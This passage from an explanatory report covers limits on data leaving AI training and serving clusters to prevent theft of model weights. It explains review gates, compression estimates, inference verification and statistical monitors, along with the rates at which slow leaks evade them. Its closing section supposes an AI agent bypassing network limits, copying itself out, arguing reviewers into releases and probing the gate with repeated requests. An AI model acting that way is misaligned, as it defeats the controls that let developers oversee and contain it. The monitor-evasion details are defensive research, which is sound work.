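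The fixed format limits how much data malicious code could leak through these numbers. Even if the code controlled every digit, 21,600 records a day could carry only about 0.7 megabytes. Having people read the numbers would add little, because a reviewer can see that a loss of 2.314 is plausible but not whether the last digit is genuine. Similarly, under the Department of Energy's exception for printed output with fixed fields, someone approves the format once rather than approving each page.

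Error messages are more urgent, because the cluster may be idle until somebody fixes the fault. If it has 16,384 processors that each cost $2 an hour, an eight-hour wait for a reviewer costs about $262,000. The gate should immediately release an error code from a fixed list and the number of the processor that failed. With 1,000 possible codes, each message carries at most 24 bits.

The full log needs shortening before anyone can read it. If every processor prints 50 lines of 100 characters, the log comes to 82 megabytes, which would take a person about 114 working days to read. Most of the lines will be identical, so software inside the cluster can send one copy of each with a count. Someone other than the programmer who asked for the log should then read the result, because letting users approve their own transfers failed at Los Alamos.

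Malicious code could hide data in sample outputs through the choice between two equally good words, and someone reading for sense wouldn't notice. Reading 500 answers of 300 words each would also take 10 hours. It makes more sense to score the answers inside the cluster, release the scores and let people read perhaps 20 of the answers that caused concern.

Performance traces record what each processor was doing at each moment, which helps programmers see why training is slow. If a trace takes up 100 megabytes per processor, a trace of all 16,000 processors in the cluster takes up 1.6 terabytes, easily enough to hold a complete copy of some models. The cluster should block its release, as Livermore blocks outgoing binary files. Staff inside can analyse the trace and send out a list of the 20 slowest operations.

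### Moving the weights themselves

A developer sometimes has to move a finished model, for example to the computers that will run it. Checkpoints, the copies a training program saves in case of a crash, need the same protection as the finished model.

The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues allows weights that exceed an enclave's outflow limit to leave only on encrypted physical media. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have passed the strictest level of vetting. The physical media rule would make it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates constantly. The draft speculates that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media.

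Encryption protects a disk only while the key stays secret. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it from leaking. The key should therefore stay in hardware that the training code can't read, and it should never travel with the disk.

### Why size helps

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Developers can often store the weights less precisely, at 4 bits each, which reduces the total to 0.5 terabytes. A damaging weapons file can be much smaller. All the files that Wen Ho Lee moved came to 806 megabytes, which could have left in about two hours under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

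Part of a weapon design can also be useful to a thief, because even a single dimension may be secret. A model is probably different. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a thief gains far less from some of the weights than from all of them. A cap on outgoing data can therefore protect the model even if it lets a small amount leak.

The amount a reviewer can read in a day gives one natural limit. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 120,000 words in 8 hours, or about 0.7 megabytes at six characters per word, including spaces. If the cluster released only text that this person had read, a 0.5-terabyte model would take about 1,900 years to leave. With 100 reviewers, it would take 19 years. With no review and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 50 days.

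These figures assume that every outgoing byte carries weight data and that nobody notices the cluster has stopped sending anything useful. A real thief would have to hide the weights among genuine reports, which would take longer. The figures are therefore the minimum time needed to steal a model of a given size, however well the thief hides the data, as long as all of it leaves by the capped route.

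The size itself is less certain. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of quality, and estimate that thieves might manage up to 100-fold. At that ratio, 2 terabytes become 20 gigabytes:

| Outflow per day | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 MB (one reviewer) | 7,600 years | 1,900 years | 76 years |
| 55 MB | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 50 days | 2 days |
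| 300 GB (a service with many customers) | 7 days | 40 hours | 1.6 hours |

The higher ratios are extrapolations, but a developer should still set its cap by the smallest copy that a thief could plausibly use. With a cap of about 55 megabytes a day, stealing a 20-gigabyte copy would take a year. The measurements, scores and reviewed text from the training run come to perhaps 3 megabytes a day, well under that cap. A training cluster that serves no customers can therefore probably work under a very strict cap.

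More time also gives the defender more chances to notice. In the simple model that Brown and colleagues use, the defender has the same probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, so the chance that it stays hidden for *T* days is:

(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 1%, a two-day theft escapes detection 98% of the time, a 50-day theft about 61% and a one-year theft less than 3%. Brown and colleagues also recommend a watermark, a pattern hidden in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. They found that it takes few resources and is reasonably hard to remove. It could help investigators find out where a copy came from, but it doesn't prevent theft.

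### Limits that developers have adopted

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced outflow limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than most of its other new controls. The report doesn't give the size of the cap.

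Anthropic gave three reasons for the limits on outbound data. They required staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had largely taken over its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving weights to isolated networks, if that became necessary.

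A developer that wants to isolate its training later could start the same way. It could measure every outward flow for a few months, find a smaller substitute for each large one, and only then lower the cap. If it cut the connection on the first day, it would probably discover many of these flows when something stopped working.

Anthropic paired the limits with what it calls two-party control. Employees who need access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. This resembles the separate procedure that finished models need. However, Anthropic designed the whole set of measures mainly to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and it excluded state hackers who target the company specifically from the threats the measures are meant to stop.

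The SL5 draft does aim to defend against such hackers, and it requires hardware to enforce the cap, so even an intruder who controls all the software in an enclave couldn't send data any faster. Under the draft, each developer sets the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also suggests ways to stay under the cap, such as combining results before they leave the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

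A cap on outgoing data has to cover all the exits together. If 10,000 servers could each send out 50 megabytes a day, together they could send out 0.5 terabytes a day without any one of them looking suspicious.

### Serving customers

Serving a model to customers requires sending out far more data than training one. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives 10 pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users would therefore receive 300 gigabytes of text a day, plus any pictures or sound. A limit on outgoing data high enough to allow this traffic could also let a 0.5-terabyte model out in under two days.

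*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) is more optimistic. Greenblatt argues that a company's best model probably doesn't generate much more data than its weights contain, because a company with that much demand would do better to train a larger model. He imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

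That compression was only a hope, though. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, which Greenblatt reports, text compressed to less than 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 bits without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the model. Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence. He later became somewhat less confident because developers had started to favour smaller models.

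Later work on compression makes stricter caps more realistic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressing them. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the answers to about 4% of their original size. If ordinary conversations shrank as much, 300 gigabytes a day would become about 12. A second computer, not subject to the cap, would have to restore the text using a weaker model whose theft would matter less.

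Rinberg and colleagues also tested a tighter limit, in which the strong model may only answer yes or no. A weaker model writes a solution, asks the strong model ten questions about it and revises it, so only 10 bits leave the protected computers. On three sets of harder problems, this corrected 7% to 38% of the answers that the weak model got wrong and the strong one got right. But the weak model did almost as well on some sets, and better on one, when it answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in real use. The result is therefore weak evidence that customers would accept a service like this.

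A developer can also check whether the answers it sends are the ones its model should have given. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating requests on a separate, trusted server. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, but if both servers use the same random numbers, they should choose almost the same tokens. Small rounding differences still cause occasional mismatches, and a thief could hide data among them. For one model with 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

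An attacker who can choose the requests could roughly halve the slowdown, from 200-fold to 100-fold, according to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026). A developer that relies on such a check should set its cap as if the check were several times weaker than reported.

Isolated training also protects a model less once the developer serves it to the public, because the developer has to copy the weights to computers that handle public requests, and those computers may then be the easiest place to steal them. Isolation is most valuable for a model that the developer hasn't released or keeps for its own research. The SL5 draft focuses mainly on this case because it predicts that the most advanced models will be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

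### Slow leaks and small secrets

A thief who stays below the daily cap can still collect the weights eventually, because the cap limits each day's transfers but not their total. This may not matter if the theft takes so long, say three years, that the model has lost its value by then. A developer could also limit the total that leaves while a particular model needs protection. If it expects that 20 gigabytes could hold a usable copy, it might allow 5 gigabytes in all and require a new decision before releasing more. A training run that sends out 3 megabytes a day would take more than four years to reach that limit.

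Statistics can help detect a slow leak. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor compares each answer with a trusted repetition and records whether it contains a suspicious mismatch. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by:

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer is suspicious and 0 if it isn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers look suspicious, and *λ* controls how much each answer changes the score. The monitor sets *λ* before it receives the answer. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. When 10% of answers are suspicious, the average factor is 1. Four suspicious answers in a row raise the score to 915.

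The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. With honest traffic, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for error in estimating *q*, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of a false alarm at no more than 1%. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. The guarantee holds only while the requests and the computers resemble those used to estimate *q*, so the developer has to recalibrate when either changes.

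In tests on four models, the monitor caught every leak by an attacker who didn't know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them could be much harder to catch. The monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on one model, but never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token on another.

Leaking 0.5 terabytes of weights at 0.03 bits per token would take about 130 trillion tokens, which is an obstacle, but a 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks could still reveal small secrets.

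No cap can fix this without stopping useful output, and a cap can't keep training methods from leaving either. RAND estimates that better algorithms raise effective computing power roughly threefold each year. A developer has to protect keys and methods as a weapons laboratory protects designs, by limiting who and what can read them. The training program needs access to the weights, but not to the keys for other systems or the team's notes on its next model.

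### Checking numbers that nobody can interpret

Even with the fixed format, malicious code could hide 0.7 megabytes of data a day in the records. That is too little for the weights but plenty for a key or a training method. If the cluster sent a record only for every hundredth step, the limit would fall to about 7 kilobytes a day, and the programmers would still get 216 points a day on each curve.

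The developer could also borrow the idea of repeating requests on a trusted server. Occasionally, a separate machine inside the cluster would load a checkpoint, repeat the next training step and compare its loss with the loss the training code reported. Rounding both to four digits should remove many of the harmless differences. If malicious code altered 1% of the records, 20 random checks would find an altered one only about 18% of the time, so the developer would need several hundred checks to be likely to catch one. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a large training run, and repeating steps of a very large model could take a lot of computation.

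### AI agents inside the cluster

An AI agent working inside the cluster might look for a way out, for example by bypassing the limits on its network access. Thiergart and colleagues count models that may try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat.

An agent is harder to guard against than a malicious library, because it can try one route after another and learn from each failure. It could also write a convincing case for releasing a file. Reviewers should therefore judge the file without reading the agent's reasons for sending it, and an agent should never review outputs, run the gate or hold the keys. A refused transfer should alert somebody, since an agent that makes 50 slightly different requests may be looking for one that works.

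A hardware cap on outflow is useful because it works the same way whatever the agent intends, and no software can raise it. But an agent could do harm without taking its weights out of the cluster. A short message might be enough to ask an accomplice for help. The agent could also use the cluster's processors for its own purposes, a risk Greenblatt raised for human intruders. The cap wouldn't prevent that, so the developer also has to monitor which programs run inside the cluster and how much computing each one uses.
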